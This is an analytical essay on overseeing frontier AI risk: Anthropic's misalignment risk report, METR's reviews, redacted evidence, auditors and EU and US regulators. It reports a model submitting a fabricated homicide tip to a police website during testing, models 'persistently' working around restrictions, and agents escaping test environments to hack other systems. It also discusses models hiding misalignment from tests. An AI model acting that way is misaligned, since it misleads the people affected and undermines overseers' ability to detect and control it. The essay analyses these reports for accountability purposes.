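risk = chance that it exists × harm it would do × chance that nobody stops it in time

Six of the report's eight main claims support this calculation, five of them by estimating its terms.

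| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | How much harm would it do? | Would anyone stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Little (claim 2) | Probably (claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely (claim 3) | No separate estimate | Somewhat likely (claim 6) |
| Unknown, in particular contexts | Low expected harm (claim 4) | Included in claim 4 | Probably (claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight routes cover the threat well enough, and claim 8 is that there is little risk of anyone deliberately engineering misalignment.

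Much of this depends on claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". A model with such capabilities could deliberately evade the checks Anthropic uses to observe and control it. Several other claims rely on Anthropic having looked for severe misalignment and found none. That is good evidence only if Anthropic would have detected any severe misalignment that existed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of severe hidden misalignment before testing, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would detect the misalignment nine times out of ten and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If the model can hide it well enough that the tests would detect it only three times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about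 the risk, because they disagree about claim 1.

Anthropic admits this weakness. It lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, may notice more often than it believes when someone is testing them, and may change suddenly in their abilities or tendencies with scale. These admissions make the report more useful to an overseer because they show what to question further.

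The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. A favourable review could count for little, because the question is whether models like Claude would hide something, and models' stated reasons are not always their real ones.

### Accepting the conclusion and rejecting the argument

Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic also gave this reason, for instance when it argued that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and that current models were not capable of this. They differed over how much Anthropic's other reasons strengthened the case.

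| Reason for thinking the risk is low | Anthropic | METR's reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe | One reason among several | The main reason |
| Severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely | A central claim | The report is far from adequate for ruling it out |
| Someone would probably notice and step in | A central claim | Monitoring is weaker than the public evidence suggests |

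An overseer can therefore accept a claim and reject the justification for it. The justification matters even when both sides would let the company carry on for now. A bank with a poor alarm may be safe while nobody in town can pick a lock, but it will need a better alarm once somebody learns. Similarly, METR's main reason gets weaker as models improve, whereas good evidence about alignment might have applied to more capable models too.

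METR had reached mixed verdicts like this before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with an earlier report's conclusion but disputed part of that report's core claim. In its March 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. Its agreement rested partly on the fact that the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident.

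The clearest case came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used the model, but METR found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also wrongly counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

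Letting reviewers supply evidence missing from a company's risk report is a sensible way to find out whether a model is dangerous, but a lenient way to judge the company's justification. Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 would have failed under the *Chenery* rule, which holds American agencies to the grounds they relied on. Reviewers who fill in the missing evidence help the public, but they also reduce the company's incentive to provide it. A reviewer could instead give one verdict on the risk and another on the company's case, and attach consequences to the verdict on the company's case. METR gives both verdicts but has no power to impose consequences.

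### Evidence the public cannot see

The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". That version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A company can mislead people in this way without lying or even intending to. Suppose monitoring caught six of the ten incidents described in an internal report, and the company removes the other four from the public version because they would reveal technical secrets. Public readers would then see monitoring catch every incident, although the reviewers would know it missed four. Those readers could not correct for this unless someone told them whether the missing evidence would strengthen or weaken the company's case,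 as the reviewers did.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or stop its publication. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after it commented but changed none of their conclusions.

A second assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published in November and was less open. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and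 could not discuss. By contrast, in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with four companies, METR could state that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted.

Anthropic may have a good reason for secrecy, since speeding up its competitors could add to the risk. But Anthropic itself decided what METR could publish, whereas in CK's case that kind of decision belonged to a court or data protection authority.

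The public may find this harder to accept because it has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty in reporting what it read. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks those scientists should be able to form their own view on difficult judgement calls. Publishing the evidence would let companies learn from each other's methods. It would also bring in scientists who could be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less than a company's staff from moving fast. And it would make it harder for a company to hire an overly friendly evaluator, because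 others could check the evaluator's work.

Where evidence must stay secret, a second team of reviewers could read the same material and say whether they agreed with the first. They would be a better check if someone other than the company chose them.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, three days after the last day the risk report covered, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of these pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for information from the public.

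Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The website had not given any description.

The police learned of this when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. By then 81 days had passed. The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

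Anthropic published an account of this and other incidents two days later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It said the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. It attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This explanation does not fit the false tip very well, because by the company's own account no restriction was blocking the model.

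The explanation about the instructions is more convincing, but it doesn't justify anything. It identifies an omission by the people who wrote the instructions, so the police can make a more specific complaint.

Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators. Both statements can be true. The harm was small because no detective wasted time on the tip and no family heard of a false lead. But the police were objecting to how the company had behaved, which can be unacceptable even when it does little harm. The harm was also small partly by luck, since a tip that looked less like spam might have reached an investigator.

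The risk report could not have answered them either. It deals with catastrophes, and a false tip about one murder is far from a catastrophe. Even if every claim in the report were correct and METR withdrew all its criticisms, that would not change the complaint from Philadelphia.

### Facts or standards?

In the police case, the two sides agree on what happened but might disagree about how soon Anthropic could have discovered the tip. Even if Anthropic could not have discovered it any sooner, the police could say that a company that can't tell what its models are submitting to police websites should not run such tests on them.

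The dispute between Anthropic and METR's reviewers is more about facts. Better experiments could help to show whether the company's tests would expose severe misalignment. The delay in Philadelphia is slight evidence that Anthropic can be slow to notice what its models do, though its response to an invented tip from one of its less capable models is a poor guide to how it would deal with a serious threat.

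Part of that dispute, however, is about how much evidence is enough. Anthropic could reply that it never set out to rule out misalignment, since it reports some and claims only that the risk is low. The judgment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" applies a stricter test. People whom a catastrophe would harm may well want the stricter test, and no experiment can determine whether they are entitled to it.

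METR and Anthropic also disagree about how to apply a standard they both use. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

| Question | Who disagrees | What would help to settle it |
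|---|---|---|
| Would tests expose severe misalignment? | Anthropic and METR | Better experiments |
| Had the models crossed the early warning threshold? | Anthropic and METR | A more precise threshold and better measurements |
| How sure must a company be before it goes ahead? | Anthropic and people who could be harmed | A decision about acceptable risk |
| How soon must a company notice and report a false tip? | Anthropic and the police | A rule about monitoring and notice |

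### Who sets the standard?

Anthropic sets most of the standards in its risk report. The thresholds come from its own safety policy, and the report lists changes to two of them since the previous report. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both changes. But when an organisation can change a threshold as it gets close to reaching it, the threshold will not reassure anybody unless the organisation justifies the change to someone else.

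The policy also determines what happens if the justification fails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a dispute over this between the critic Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin charged that the latest version of the policy had abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the policy would not require Anthropic to act even if METR found its case inadequate.

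Cotra thinks it is too early for outsiders to just check companies against standards, because the industry has no shared standards and companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants evaluators to investigate the important questions about risk as scientists would, whether or not a company has made a claim about them. Shared standards could then develop from the evidence, and she wants them to apply to every company. Until then, each company will keep deciding how much risk to accept.

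In September Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and compared this to regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would often have to refuse an audit.

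METR has since gained better evidence and more freedom to criticise. Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. This doesn't answer Gyges's objection about authority, because Anthropic can still dismiss METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

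In Bovens's terms, METR can question the company and pass judgement, but any consequences have to come from others, such as customers, investors, staff or a government. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is closer to the company and helps choose its board, could request an external review of the risk report but had not done so.

### Safety cases, auditors and regulators

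OpenAI has tried to tie its decisions more closely to stated reasons. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it announced that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Anthropic's eight claims form much the same kind of argument. An overseer can ask what supports each claim and what would follow if it were false, which is much harder to do with a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously. If reviewers see a safety case before the company acts on it, an objection can still stop the model from proceeding. METR's October review came three months after the date to which Anthropic's conclusion applied.

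But a review before release does little good if the reviewer isn't free to say no. If the same company writes the case, decides how strong it must be and approves it, the process could become the ritual that Binns feared from banks. Even a well-organised argument can rest on a claim that nobody knows how to test, and claim 1 of Anthropic's report may be such a claim.

Outside auditors are supposed to supply some of the missing independence. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work without them. If they instead audit each company against its own policy, they could find that Anthropic applied its thresholds correctly without judging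 whether those thresholds were set at the right level.

The agreement carries out voluntary commitments the companies made at the White House in September. Such commitments alone do not give an auditor the power to stop a model's release. A company that ignored a bad audit would risk embarrassment and perhaps new legislation. That risk may be enough to influence the company, but only if the public learns about the audit.

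European regulators have stronger powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) says that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can also fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum would be 300 million.

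Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could demand reasons for releasing a model but not for running an experiment like the one that produced the false tip.

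The US Federal Trade Commission has demanded testimony from Anthropic executives as part of an investigation into AI companies, Axios reported in October. The agency is using its general power against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could accuse a company of deception for knowingly publishing a misleading risk report. That charge would be much harder to bring against a company that published weak evidence, admitted its limitations and let reviewers call the evidence inadequate.
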